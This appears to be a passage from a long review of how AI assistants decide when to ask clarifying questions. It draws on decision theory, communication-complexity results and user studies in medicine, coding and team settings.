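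A second program changed presentation slides in response to voice commands. It transcribed "Next slide please" as "Next slide Luiz" but correctly advanced the slide, because the error left little doubt about what the speaker wanted. When the speaker spoke to the audience, the program could usually treat the speech as not meant for it and stay silent.

The slide program also changed tactics when its questions didn't work. After one correction, its best option was to suggest what the user might want and ask for confirmation. If the user kept rejecting its suggestions, it became more likely that the whole exchange had gone wrong. After the third turn, troubleshooting the exchange had a higher expected utility than another guess. Paek and Horvitz support the design with sample dialogues but don't compare it with a simpler system.

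A companion report, *Grounding Criterion* (Horvitz and Paek, 2000), proposes using decision theory to determine how much mutual understanding is enough. The break-even probability is a crude way to do this, because it expresses "sufficient for current purposes" as a number that depends on what those purposes are worth.

### Why uncertainty alone is a poor guide

A rule that has the assistant ask whenever it is unsure enough would leave out the payoffs. De Ruiter and Cummins (2012), in *A model of intentional communication*, describe a listener who knows which expressions tend to go with which intentions and updates the probabilities rapidly by Bayes' rule. They use the model to predict, among other things, how listeners repair misunderstandings. One could turn a model like this into such a rule by setting an entropy level above which the listener asks.

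A fixed entropy threshold doesn't account for how the answer will be used. Suppose the assistant thinks the tin is equally likely to hold either of two water-based paints. The entropy is 0.69 nats, but the assistant has no reason to ask which paint it is, because water thins both. Now suppose it is 95 per cent sure the paint is water-based rather than oil-based. The entropy is only 0.20 nats. But if a mistake would lose 300 points, 95 per cent is below the break-even of 97 per cent, so the assistant should ask before recommending water.

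Entropy is more useful for choosing between questions, as long as it counts only differences that would change the advice. *PleaSQLarify* (2026), which studies database questions asked in ordinary language, treats repair as narrowing down the possible meanings step by step. A good question separates those meanings by what the person should do next. For paint, the assistant could ask, "Does the label tell you to clean your brushes with water?" She can answer that without knowing what an enamel is.

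An assistant could also reason harder about what she probably meant instead of asking her. *A simple repair mechanism can alleviate computational demands of pragmatic reasoning* (van Arkel, Woensdregt and colleagues, 2020) compared simulated agents that reason about each other with agents that can signal trouble and ask. Asking reduced the computation but made the exchanges longer, and the balance depended heavily on how the repair mechanism worked. When two people talk, they do the extra reasoning as well as spending the extra time. When a person talks to an assistant, the computer does the extra reasoning and the person spends the extra time, which is a point in favour of thinking first, although the assistant still can't work out what is in the tin by reasoning more.

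Relying on the person to object is also risky. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) reports that a survey of twelve languages found that people initiate repair about once every 1.4 minutes on average. It also cites a 2016 experiment by Corti and Gillespie in which people did so less often through a text interface, and less often still when they knew that an artificial agent had produced the words. That was long before current chatbots, so habits may have changed. If the result still holds, people may not tell a chatbot about misunderstandings they would raise at once with a friend.

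### Working around a difference in context

Asking first isn't always efficient, even when partners know that their contexts differ. Ghazi and colleagues prove this in a model with two partners, Alice and Bob. Alice has private information x and Bob has private information y. Bob wants to know g(x, y), where the function g represents the context. Alice doesn't know g and has only an approximation, f, which gives the same answer in most cases.

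If Alice is the assistant, x is what it knows about paint and y is what the woman knows about her tin. g is the question she wants answered, and f is the assistant's rough idea of that question.

Ghazi and colleagues show that partners who first agree on one function and then use it may have to communicate far more than the task requires. If x and y are each 20 bits long, Alice could send Bob everything she knows in 20 bits. Agreeing on a function can take some fixed fraction of a million bits, because a function has to specify an answer for each of the million or so values that y might have. In the case they use for the proof, Bob could have worked out the answer without hearing from Alice at all.

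Their alternative leaves the disagreement in place:

1. Alice and Bob draw the same random sample of values that y might have.
2. Alice sends the answer that her version of the function gives for each one.
3. Bob has a limited list of candidate rules, and he picks the one that best matches her answers.
4. He applies that rule to the real y, which only he knows.

If k bits would have been enough with a shared function, a fixed multiple of k is enough here, as long as x and y are independent. This adds some errors, at a rate guaranteed to be at most about twice the rate at which f and g disagree, plus a small margin.

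The guarantee weakens when the partners' private information is strongly correlated. Suppose Alice and Bob have nearly identical lists of n yes-or-no entries. Bob wants to know whether the lists differ in an odd or even number of places within a group of entries. If both know the group, Alice needs to send only one bit, to tell Bob whether she has an odd number of yeses in it. If her idea of the group is off by a few entries, her bit is no more useful to him than a coin toss.

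Her version of the question is still close to his, since the lists seldom differ on those few entries. Yet Ghazi and colleagues prove that the communication required rises from one bit to the order of √n bits, or around a thousand for lists of a million entries. The partners have so much in common that a very short message could have been enough, but only if both knew exactly what it was about.

The workaround also needs something in common, because both partners must draw the same examples. *The Power of Shared Randomness in Uncertain Communication* (Ghazi and Sudan, 2018) shows that without any shared randomness, the amount of communication needed can grow with the size of the problem, though the proven growth is extremely slow. Very poor sharing is enough, even if each bit in Bob's copy of Alice's random bits is flipped with probability 0.49, which is barely better than an unrelated copy.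 The bound on communication is then up to 2,500 times as large as with perfect sharing, so "efficient" here means only that the amount needed doesn't grow with the size of the problem.

These theorems measure communication in bits, but a person would care more about time and effort. The lower bounds come from cases researchers built to be difficult. The theorems don't show that a question about paint is a bad idea, but they do undermine the assumption that partners must settle their differences in context before either can say anything useful to the other.

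### Giving a conditional answer

An assistant can do something similar to Alice's message in ordinary language by giving the woman a conditional answer, with water for water-based paint and white spirit for oil-based. She then doesn't have to wait for a second reply.

If the assistant again leaves 5 per cent for rarer paints, the two branches cover 95 per cent of the possibilities. If she picks the right branch nine times out of ten, the advice she gets fits 85.5 per cent of the time. With the same payoffs and default acceptance rates as before, this is worth about 3.3 points, compared with −1.5 for plain advice about water. A question that raised p to 0.9 would be worth 4.8 points before subtracting the trouble of answering it. The conditional answer is therefore better if answering the question is at least 1.5 points more trouble for her than reading an extra sentence.

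A conditional answer works well when the advice depends on one missing fact and the person knows that fact. If she doesn't know what type of paint is in the tin, she can't choose a branch or answer a question about the type, but the jar-lid test would still work.

Each independent yes-or-no unknown can also double the number of branches, so two unknowns need up to four branches and five need up to 32, which is too many to read. At that point it is better to ask about the unknown that removes the most branches and answer conditionally on the rest.

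### What developers tell their models

The Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidance on how its models should behave, covers this choice. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) lists misunderstanding the task among the risks of letting an assistant act. For example, a user might ask it to "clean up my desktop" and lose all their files. According to the Model Spec, the assistant should consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate".

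The first half of this is close to value-of-information analysis, because an action is sensitive to an assumption when a different assumption would make the action wrong. The words "as appropriate" don't specify the threshold. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the Spec partly describes the company's models and partly sets a target for them, so the Spec isn't evidence of how often the models ask.

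Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, pays more attention to the drawbacks of asking. It warns that an assistant working alone on a long task can waste a lot of time waiting for a person, and suggests that the assistant keep working in the meantime and make choices that are easy to see and undo. It says the best time to stop and check is just before a potentially destructive step.

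Under the break-even rule, a choice the user can easily undo has a small L and needs little certainty, while a destructive one has a large L and needs a lot. Neither company's passage gives a number or covers how likely the user is to notice a mistake, which matters as much as the stakes under the rule. An assistant that is 95 per cent sure "clean up my desktop" means sorting the files into folders can probably go ahead, since the user will see the folders and can move the files back. If it is 95 per cent sure the user wants the files deleted, it should ask, particularly if the user might not miss them for a month.

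## Asking questions before answering

Besides being able to change the advice, a good clarifying question has to be one that the person can answer. Suppose the woman with the thickened paint has just asked what to do, and the assistant could ask her one of three questions. From best to worst, they are:

1. "Does the label tell you to clean your brushes with water?" If it does, water will thin the paint, and if it says white spirit, she needs white spirit. She only has to read the tin.
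2. "Is it an alkyd or an acrylic?" The answer would separate the same two kinds of paint, but many people don't know these words. She might look them up, give up or guess.
3. "What colour is it?" She can answer at once, but the advice is the same for every colour.

The question about colour is worth nothing. If only one person in five can answer the question about alkyds, it is worth about a fifth as much as the question about the label, and wrong guesses could make asking it worse than not asking.

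People who report software bugs also leave out facts that matter. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, had GPT-5 rewrite bug reports to leave out some kinds of information. A coding agent then fixed 24 per cent of the bugs, compared with 44 per cent when it had the complete reports. Leaving out error messages seemed to do the most damage. Leaving out descriptions of what the program should have done seemed to do less, although the estimates were too imprecise for a firm ranking.

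They also studied which questions people could answer, counting a question as answerable if the complete report contained the answer. Answerable questions tended to be about something the person could see, copy or run, such as "Which Python version?" To answer "What is the optimal version?", the person would have to solve the problem themselves. Only 37 per cent of GPT-5's questions were answerable by this standard, though the true figure may be higher because people often know things they leave out of even a full report.

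### How often models ask

Omar Shaikh and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models did far less than people to establish understanding and tended to carry on as if they already had it. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label each turn in logs from two chat services, WildChat and Bing Chat. The assistants asked for clarification in about 2 per cent of their turns, compared with 6 per cent for users. Roughly a fifth of users' turns corrected a misunderstanding or restated a request, compared with at most 7 per cent in a dataset where a person played the assistant, though the tasks differed.

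A rate of 2 per cent isn't low by human standards, since the people who played the assistant also asked for clarification in 2 per cent of their turns. *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game* (Tomlin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes recordings of 18 pairs of people solving puzzles in the video game Portal 2. Automatic labels marked 532 of about 24,500 utterances as requests for clarification, or about 2 per cent, though these labels agreed only modestly with human ones.

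The players spoke in bursts of four or five words and made one request for clarification every 77 seconds on average. When one player asked the other to put a portal "up here", the other asked "Where?" and quickly learned which wall was meant. A chatbot that doesn't ask can write a whole page based on a misunderstanding. In the chat logs, 45 per cent of the assistants' turns contained more than the user had reasonably asked for.

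It is therefore more useful to measure whether a model asks questions when it needs to. Shaikh and colleagues built a test from 1,740 real opening messages. Some were clear, and others, such as code pasted in without instructions, needed a question. Leading models of the time handled 96 per cent of the clear messages properly but asked a suitable question about only 2 per cent of the others.

Shaikh and colleagues also trained a small model to forecast trouble from the user's message alone, and used its forecasts to decide when Llama 3.1 8B should ask a question. Llama then scored 54 per cent on the whole test, compared with an average of 23 per cent for unaided models. The gap probably overstates the method's benefit, because similar forecasters had selected the test messages, keeping those on which their predictions were correct and most confident. On ordinary messages the forecaster had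 an AUROC of just 0.61.

More recent models differ widely in how often they ask questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models in 100 sessions each of simulated office work, with incomplete instructions and a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52 per cent of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude did ask, their first question came on average 43 and 50 per cent of the way through the work, respectively, so they might already have had a lot to redo. Newer models have since replaced all three.

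When recent agents do ask questions, the questions can be sensible. In an example from *AM-Bench* (2026), a task to filter bank transactions lacked necessary details, so the agent asked which company to look for, where to put the results and what format to use. *ClarEval* (2026) found that the coding model GPT5-Coder often combined several important questions in one turn, while Qwen2.5-Coder spread them over more turns. For most models, this habit changed little with the type of ambiguity, so it seems to depend more on the model than on the problem.

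### Answering too early

Misunderstandings tend to follow one another. In the WildChat logs, the chance that a user's turn signalled a misunderstanding was 12 per cent at the start of a conversation, but 30 per cent if the previous turn had signalled one. In Bing Chat, it rose from 8 to 32 per cent. This doesn't prove that one misunderstanding causes the next, because a difficult request could cause both.

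In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) kept the task constant but split its complete instructions into pieces, and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one math problem, for example, the user first asked when a boy would be ready for a snowball fight. Later messages gave the number of snowballs he needed, how fast he made them and how fast they melted.

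Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, scores were on average 39 per cent lower when models received an instruction in pieces over several turns than when they received it all at once. Models that received all the pieces together in one list did almost as well as with the original instruction, so the rewording didn't cause the drop. The drop came mainly from inconsistency rather than lost ability. A model's best attempts at a task were only 16 per cent worse on average, but the gap between its best and worst attempts more than doubled.

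A likely cause is that the models answered before they had the facts. On the coding and mathematics tasks, conversations averaged 31 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64 when it waited until the last fifth. Some of this difference may come from the design, because a simulated conversation ended as soon as an answer was correct, which tends to put a correct first attempt near the end.

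Better evidence comes from a version in which the user finished by restating everything. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59 per cent when it got the information piece by piece, 77 per cent after the restatement, and 91 per cent when it got the same list without any earlier conversation. In the last two cases the model had all the information when it gave its final answer, so the earlier exchange itself seems to have lowered its score by about 14 points. Laban and colleagues found that models kept using assumptions from their early attempts and that their answers grew longer with each new try.

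A question can obtain a fact and also keep a wrong guess out of the conversation. If the assistant had recommended water before learning that the tin held enamel, that recommendation might still have influenced its next answer.

The users were simulated, the models dated from early 2025 or before, and nobody had instructed the models to ask questions. The simulation also made the task easier in one respect, because the user eventually supplied every missing piece of information whether or not the model asked for it.

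### Training models to ask better questions

The natural way to train a model to ask is to reward it when the task eventually succeeds. Vijayvargiya and colleagues judged this too expensive for software, because a coding agent would have to attempt a whole repair for every set of questions. They instead rewarded a small model, CLARITI, for properties of the questions themselves:

- the incomplete report doesn't already answer them
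- they are specific to this bug and don't repeat one another
- the complete report answers them
- they ask for the kinds of information most closely associated with successful repairs

The reward is the average of the scores for the four properties. If a set of questions does too badly on one property, it gets no reward, and the system doesn't score it on the rest. This stops the model from getting an easy reward by asking for information already in the report, which a person could certainly provide.

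They then tested the questions on 250 incomplete reports, with GPT-5 playing the user and answering from the complete report:

| Who asked | Bugs fixed | Questions per bug |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but with the complete report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI leads GPT-5 by only three bugs, so its main advantage is that it asks fewer questions. About 26 per cent of its questions were about the error itself, compared with 10 per cent of GPT-5's. When a report mentioned stray spaces in a PDF, CLARITI asked for screenshots, an example that reproduced the problem and the software versions. GPT-5 asked, among other things, how an intermediate file represented the spaces, which few users would know. On another bug, CLARITI asked nothing, while GPT-5 asked only questions that the user couldn't answer.

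A version of CLARITI trained without the reward for answerability raised the success rate only to 24.4 per cent. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by filling the agent's context with useless material. That may be right, but GPT-5 nano's questions were no more answerable and still raised the rate to 29.6 per cent. The experiment also doesn't measure how much the questions irritate real users, who might stop answering after the second one.

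### What a question does to the person's own checking

So far, this section has discussed questions as a way to improve the assistant's answer. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how being asked questions affects the person who then reads the answer. Each of the 180 participants worked through three of six everyday scenarios, such as renting a flat, planning a trip or buying a smart lock. Half got the assistant's answer straight away, and the other half first answered two multiple-choice questions in each scenario.

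Every scenario involved three decisions, each with a fixed requirement and an open preference. In the smart lock scenario, for example, the lock had to be installed within a week, but the person could choose to install it themselves or pay a fitter. The requirements stayed on the screen throughout. The assistant asked about two of the three preferences.

The researchers had prepared the answers in advance. Each person received one answer that met all the requirements and two that each broke a single requirement. For people who had answered questions, one broken requirement concerned a topic the questions had covered, and the other concerned the one topic they had not. Even the faulty answers respected the preferences people had chosen. For example, someone who wanted to install the lock themselves might get a plan for doing so in which the mounting bracket took two weeks to arrive.

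People who had answered questions felt better understood. They rated the assistant's grasp of their requirements and preferences at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.9 in the other group, and were more satisfied. They also felt less need to double-check. On average they spent 55 seconds reading an answer before judging it, while the other group spent 81. General trust in the assistant did not differ clearly between the groups.

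They accepted more answers as they stood, with 76 per cent of correct answers accepted compared with 61 per cent in the other group, and 52 per cent of faulty ones compared with 39 per cent. The results for faulty answers depended heavily on where the fault was:

| | No questions | Questions, fault in another matter | Questions, fault in a matter they touched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the whole answer unchanged | 39% | 43% | 60% |
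| Left the faulty paragraph unchanged | 57% | 59% | 72% |
| Named the fault in a written request | 38% | 37% | 23% |

When the fault lay elsewhere, people did about as well as those who had answered no questions. Nearly all the extra acceptance concerned matters the assistant had asked about. People sometimes said later that they had noticed the fault, and in 24 per cent of those cases they had left the paragraph alone.

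Whether this does harm overall depends on how often the assistant is right. If a good answer helps as much as a bad one hurts, then at these acceptance rates asking helps overall when more than 46 per cent of answers are correct. If a bad answer does three times as much harm, as with the enamel, the threshold is 72 per cent. The researchers had fixed the share of correct answers in the experiment at a third, so the questions could not raise it. In real use, a good question should make the answer more accurate. Part of the difference for correct answers is a real benefit, because people who had answered no questions got options that the software had picked at random, and some had good reason to ask for a change.

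The stakes were low, since nobody had to live with the flat or the lock. The experiment also tested only questions about preferences. A question about a missing fact, such as the type of paint, might lead people to check that fact more carefully.

### How a question creates false agreement

A person who chooses to install a lock themselves and then reads a plan for doing so has good reason to think the assistant understood that choice. This doesn't show that the plan meets their deadline, but installation now feels settled. The person then wrongly assumes that they and the assistant agree on the whole plan, when they have agreed only on who will install the lock.

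The same could happen with the paint. Suppose the woman had said at the start that it was an enamel, and the assistant had asked whether she was using a brush or a roller. If the assistant then said, "For a smooth brushed finish, stir in a little water," it would sound as if it had taken everything she said into account.

Zheng and colleagues offer both this explanation and another, that people relax when an answer visibly suits their tastes, whether or not anyone asked about them. Their experiment can't separate the two because the questions and the tailored answers always came together. A further experiment could tailor answers to preferences people volunteered, without asking any questions.

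Zheng and colleagues suggest several remedies, none of which they tested. An assistant could show which requirements it has checked and which parts of its answer rest on assumptions. It could run extra checks on whatever it asked about, since people are less likely to find faults there. It could also prompt people to compare the answer with their requirements.

The simplest of these is probably to restate each requirement beside the detail that has to meet it: "You need the lock installed within a week. The bracket takes two weeks to arrive." Anyone who reads both sentences can see the conflict. Plain descriptions of the chosen piece worked similarly in the block puzzle. Restating the requirements may also help the model, as it did for GPT-4o. A general assurance that the plan meets every requirement would be riskier, because an assistant can write this just as easily when it is false.

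### Questions that interrupt a group

A probing question tends to reopen a matter by asking people to re-examine something they already believe. The questions in the smart lock scenario seemed to settle a matter instead. In *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2026) trained agents to interrupt a group's reasoning with probing questions without supplying the answer.

In one task, a group sees four cards, such as D, A, 4 and 7, and has to decide which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right choice is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. Turning over the 4 is useless, though tempting, because the rule allows either a vowel or a consonant on its other side. In a sample dialogue, the agent asks why the 7 is relevant, and a member works out that a vowel on its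 other side would break the rule. In the other task, three members work out the weights of coloured blocks with a balance scale.

Nath and colleagues compared six ways of training the agent. One, designed for such interruptions, taught the agent to take account of where the members' beliefs conflict. Groups with this agent found the right cards 49 per cent of the time, compared with 35 to 42 per cent for groups with agents trained in the other five ways.

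The effect on common ground was less consistent. Nath and colleagues measured common ground by the statements all members agreed on. They tested one condition in which members could respond to the interruptions as they liked, and another in which members were told to acknowledge interruptions but not act on them.

| Task and condition | Agent designed to interrupt | Other five agents |
|---|---|---|
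| Cards, free response | 20.1% of possible statements | 18.0–21.0% |
| Cards, acknowledge only | 19.6% | 17.8–20.1% |
| Blocks, free response | 5.1 statements | 3.8–5.7 |
| Blocks, acknowledge only | 8.3 statements | 3.9–5.8 |

The specially designed agent clearly increased common ground in only one of the four comparisons, and that result was odd because the members were supposed to be resisting. Nath and colleagues suggest that the members kept rephrasing the same claims until they settled on them. It is also possible that GPT-4o, which extracted the shared beliefs from the dialogues, counted repetition as agreement.

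More common ground isn't always better, because a group can agree on something false, such as the wrong weight for a block. When members could respond freely in the block task, the groups that agreed on the most statements also had the highest error rate. About 17 per cent of their shared beliefs were false, compared with 7 per cent for groups with the specially designed agent.

Every one of these groups had an interrupting agent of some kind, so the results can't show whether interruptions are better than leaving a group alone. They also can't show how long a group of people would put up with interruptions, because every group member was a language model.

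## Advising a person or a team

An assistant that can produce the right answer may still leave the person no better off. The best evidence of this comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) worked with doctors to write ten scenarios, such as a student getting a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. They asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine being the patient. Each person chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind the choice. A separate group of doctors had listed the relevant conditions for each scenario.

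Bean and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. The researchers also gave the complete scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Mentioned one while talking to a person | Chose the right level of care, working alone |
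|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Whichever model they used, people named a relevant condition in their final answers less than 34.5 per cent of the time. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate of a little under half. People with a model identified the right level of care less than 44.2 per cent of the time, no better than the control group.

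The models made no clear difference to what people decided to do, and they made people worse at explaining why. The control group had a good alternative in the NHS website, so this doesn't show that the advice was worse than no advice.

The well-known gap between models and their users is also mostly in naming conditions. An answer needed only one correct condition to score, which favours longer lists, and people listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The models by themselves chose the right level of care, which matters more to a patient, only 56 per cent of the time, so they had less accurate advice to give.

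### Where the knowledge gets lost

Averaged over the three models, the success rate for naming conditions fell 26 points, from 95 per cent to 69 per cent, when a person described the scenario. It fell at least another 34 points between the conversation and the person's final answer, so the larger drop came after the model gave its advice. The split between the two drops is approximate, because people could also name conditions they had thought of themselves.

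To see what people left out, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the 1,800 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of the 30, the person's first message contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One person with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

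The scenario contained all of those facts along with irrelevant details about the patient's life, so participants had to decide what to mention. The woman with the thickened paint had the same difficulty, because she knew what was in the tin but not that it mattered.

Legal advice seems to have a similar problem. For *LexPilot* (2026), a benchmark for legal assistants, researchers showed 16 students the facts of real civil cases for two minutes and asked them to write to a legal assistant from memory. The law students included 87 per cent of the key details, while the others included 68 per cent in messages that were almost as long. Law students may remember legal facts better, but the result suggests asking people to write more won't be enough if they don't know which facts matter.

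The models also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, a model started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the person gave more details. In two others, a model focused on a single term that wasn't central to the scenario, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, a model recommended calling both a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

A person's omission can't always be separated from a model's mistake. Two people described the headache scenario to GPT-4o in very similar words, including the stiff neck and the sensitivity to light. The model told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second person had said that the headache came on suddenly, a classic sign of bleeding around the brain, so the model may have been responding to a real difference, though Bean and colleagues present the two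 answers as inconsistent. Its advice to the first person was still a serious mistake, because a terrible headache with a stiff neck is alarming enough without that detail. The model could have asked how the headache began, or sent both people to hospital.

People had as much trouble using the answers. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34 per cent of these were right. Of the conditions that people listed in their final answers, 39 per cent were right, which is hardly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. When Bean and colleagues asked people to justify their choices, one said "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another had a better method, which was to deliberately hold back a piece of information and then use it to test the model's suggestions.

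Participants who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes, though they had been no better at choosing the level of care and worse at identifying the conditions.

Bean and colleagues then replaced the human participants with GPT-4o playing patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61 per cent of the time, far more often than people did, and their scores barely predicted which scenarios people would find hard. Much of the evidence on clarifying questions comes from simulated users, so it may overstate how much real users would gain.

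### When the assistant asks for the history

Doctors ask questions rather than relying on patients to know what matters. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes a classic study in which doctors had reached their final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients after only reading the referral letter and taking the history. The models in the Oxford experiment date from 2024 and were not told to conduct an interview, so a model that asks for the history might do better.

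Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, tested this with 13,917 users of the Fitbit app who had real symptoms. They randomly assigned each user to one of five versions of an assistant built on Google's Gemini:

- The basic version let the user guide the conversation.
- Two versions worked from the standard questions that doctors use, such as when the symptom began and what makes it worse. One asked every question and the other could skip irrelevant ones.
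- Two versions chose their own questions. One revised its list of possible diagnoses after every turn, and the other gave a list only at the end.

Breda and colleagues scored the assistants by checking whether their top five diagnoses included the one users said they had received from a healthcare provider. The four versions that interviewed users were on average about 28 per cent more accurate than the basic one. The versions that asked standard questions were right 78 per cent of the time and those that chose their own questions 72 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. An assistant may not need to find the best question as long as it asks a reasonable set of questions before it answers.

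This is good evidence that an interview helps the assistant, but it doesn't show that the user makes a better decision, because Breda and colleagues scored only the assistant's list and not what people did with it. People chose badly from two suggestions in the Oxford experiment, and they could do worse with a list of five. Some users had also received their diagnosis before the conversation, which may have affected how they described their symptoms.

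Breda and colleagues also report that the assistant was more accurate than doctors who read the same conversations. But the doctors were overhearers, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would do with the patient in front of them.

Simply telling a model to ask questions can make its advice worse. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) reports that models in MediQ, a 2024 benchmark, made worse diagnoses when prompted to ask follow-up questions. One possible reason the Fitbit assistants' results differed is that they had either a list of questions or a set number of turns, so they relied less on the model to judge when it had enough information.

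User satisfaction is a poor guide here. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 people compared an assistant that asks for context with the model it was built from. They preferred the one that asks, including for its helpfulness and how well it tailored its answers. But in the smart lock experiment, people who had answered questions felt better understood and also accepted more of the faulty answers.

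We lack an experiment that gives people a model that interviews them and then scores the decisions those people make. Veeva's *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration* describes a trial that comes fairly close. The trial compares people in China who use the language model DeepSeek with people who use a search engine. It also records each person's guess before they get help, which should show whether the help made their judgement better or worse.

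### Teams that hold different facts

Sometimes only one member of a team knows the fact that would change the advice. Psychologists study this with a task called a hidden profile. Suppose three friends are choosing between two decorators, Ash and Birch. All three know the same two good things about Ash, and each knows a different good thing about Birch. Ash looks better to each friend, by two to one, but if they shared everything they knew, Birch would win by three to two.

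Groups often choose Ash. Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, describe three habits that lead them there:

- They negotiate over the preferences they arrived with.
- They mostly discuss facts that everyone already knows.
- They give more weight to facts that somebody else can confirm.

The facts about Ash are common ground, and they support the wrong answer. More agreement on them would only make the friends more confident in that answer. They need someone to bring up a fact the others lack.

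Zercher and colleagues tested whether an AI team member could help teams solve a hidden profile task. They divided 215 people into 81 teams. Some teams had no AI member, some had a ChatGPT-based member with access to all the relevant information, and the rest had one with access to only part of it, like the human members.

Teams whose AI had all the information made more accurate decisions than teams of people alone. They trusted the AI more and used its information better. Teams whose AI had only part of the information did no better than teams of people alone. They were somewhat less prone to the usual habits, but mistrusted the AI and spent more of the discussion criticizing it.

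An AI that knows everything about both decorators can work out the answer by itself, so its teams' success may show only that people will listen to a partner who has all the information. The AI with partial information failed to help, and that result is more relevant to ordinary work, where an assistant has read only some of the files and has not attended the meetings. Zercher and colleagues call the experiment exploratory, and with about 27 teams in each condition, it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

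The experiment also shows a problem with describing shared context as a single amount. The AI with all the information knew everything each person knew, so the overlap was complete, but it still had something new to tell each of them. Advice is useful when the adviser knows what the person knows and something more, and a single figure for overlap doesn't measure both.

### An adviser for teams in a hurry

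An adviser to a team under time pressure has to decide what to say while the situation is changing. Researchers in the ASIST (Artificial Social Intelligence Supporting Teams) programme built AI advisers for teams of three who had to find bombs and coordinate to dispose of them in a version of Minecraft. The advisers watched the game and sent text advice, with a few prepared replies for the player to choose from. The researchers recorded 1,160 trials.

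Bendell, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork*, used these trials to study how a team's traits affect its view of itself and its adviser. They sorted teams by taskwork potential, which is how well members are likely to do the parts of the job they can do alone, and teamwork potential, which is how well they are likely to work together. Such a profile can give an adviser a rough idea of a team's members before they have said anything. Partners would otherwise need many interactions to form that idea.

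Teams with more of either kind of potential viewed their own teamwork more favourably, partly because they performed better. Teams with more potential also liked their adviser better, but a team's performance had no significant effect on its opinion of the adviser.

The same adviser could therefore get good ratings from a strong team and poor ones from a weak team without having helped either. Bendell and colleagues conclude that advisers should adapt to the team's traits. That is plausible, but a link between traits and ratings doesn't show that adapting would improve performance.

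The prepared replies were a sensible way to avoid misunderstandings in an experiment, since the advisers didn't have to interpret free text. But they also made mistakes harder to correct, because a player who saw that the adviser had misread the situation could say so only if one of the replies fit.

### How an assistant's wording spreads

Wrong advice from an assistant can affect a team even when the team suspects it is wrong. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) gave 20 teams of three or four people a puzzle about cursed treasure chests. The teams had 40 minutes to work out which pattern of gems went with each curse. For example, the "octopus curse" meant that no gems touched each other.

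At set times, the team heard a clue from a recorded voice that the experimenters introduced as an AI assistant. Half the teams heard true clues, such as that the octopus rule involved the separation between the gems, and half heard false ones, such as that it involved their sizes. The voice sounded human for some teams and robotic for others. Because the recordings didn't depend on what the team was doing, Riedl and colleagues could compare how people talked just before and just after each clue.

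The clues changed what teams talked about. After the assistant mentioned a curse, the team was 1.5 times as likely to discuss it as at other times. False clues drew about as much attention as true ones.

The assistant's clues also changed the words that teams used. Riedl and colleagues measured how often people used the assistant's term for a curse instead of one of their own. After a clue, that share rose by 6 percentage points on average, by 14 when the assistant's voice sounded human and by about 3 when it sounded robotic. Whether the clues were true made no statistically significant difference.

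One team had called the gems "diamonds" seven times in the first fifteen minutes. Then the assistant gave a false clue that used the word "gems". The team couldn't see the pattern the clue described, but they used "gem" all eight times they referred to the objects before the next clue. When a later clue contradicted what they had seen, one member suggested that the clues were meant to throw them off, and another replied, "we have to trust the Puzzle Master."

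Riedl and colleagues suggest that teams are watching for errors in the substance of bad advice and pick up its incidental words without noticing. Teams with false clues adopted more of the assistant's incidental vocabulary, while teams with true clues moved away from it. But most of the evidence for this explanation concerns one word, "gem", in ten teams of each kind.

Teams don't always copy their assistant's terms. One team already had a name that worked, "heartbreak", for the curse that its assistant called the "quadruple bypass". The team kept using its own name even though it trusted the assistant and had good reason to.

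An assistant's influence can continue after people stop using it. In another experiment by Riedl and colleagues, people answered customer complaints with help from ChatGPT, which the researchers had told to be either empathic or formal. When the participants later talked face to face with another person, their speech showed traces of ChatGPT's wording.

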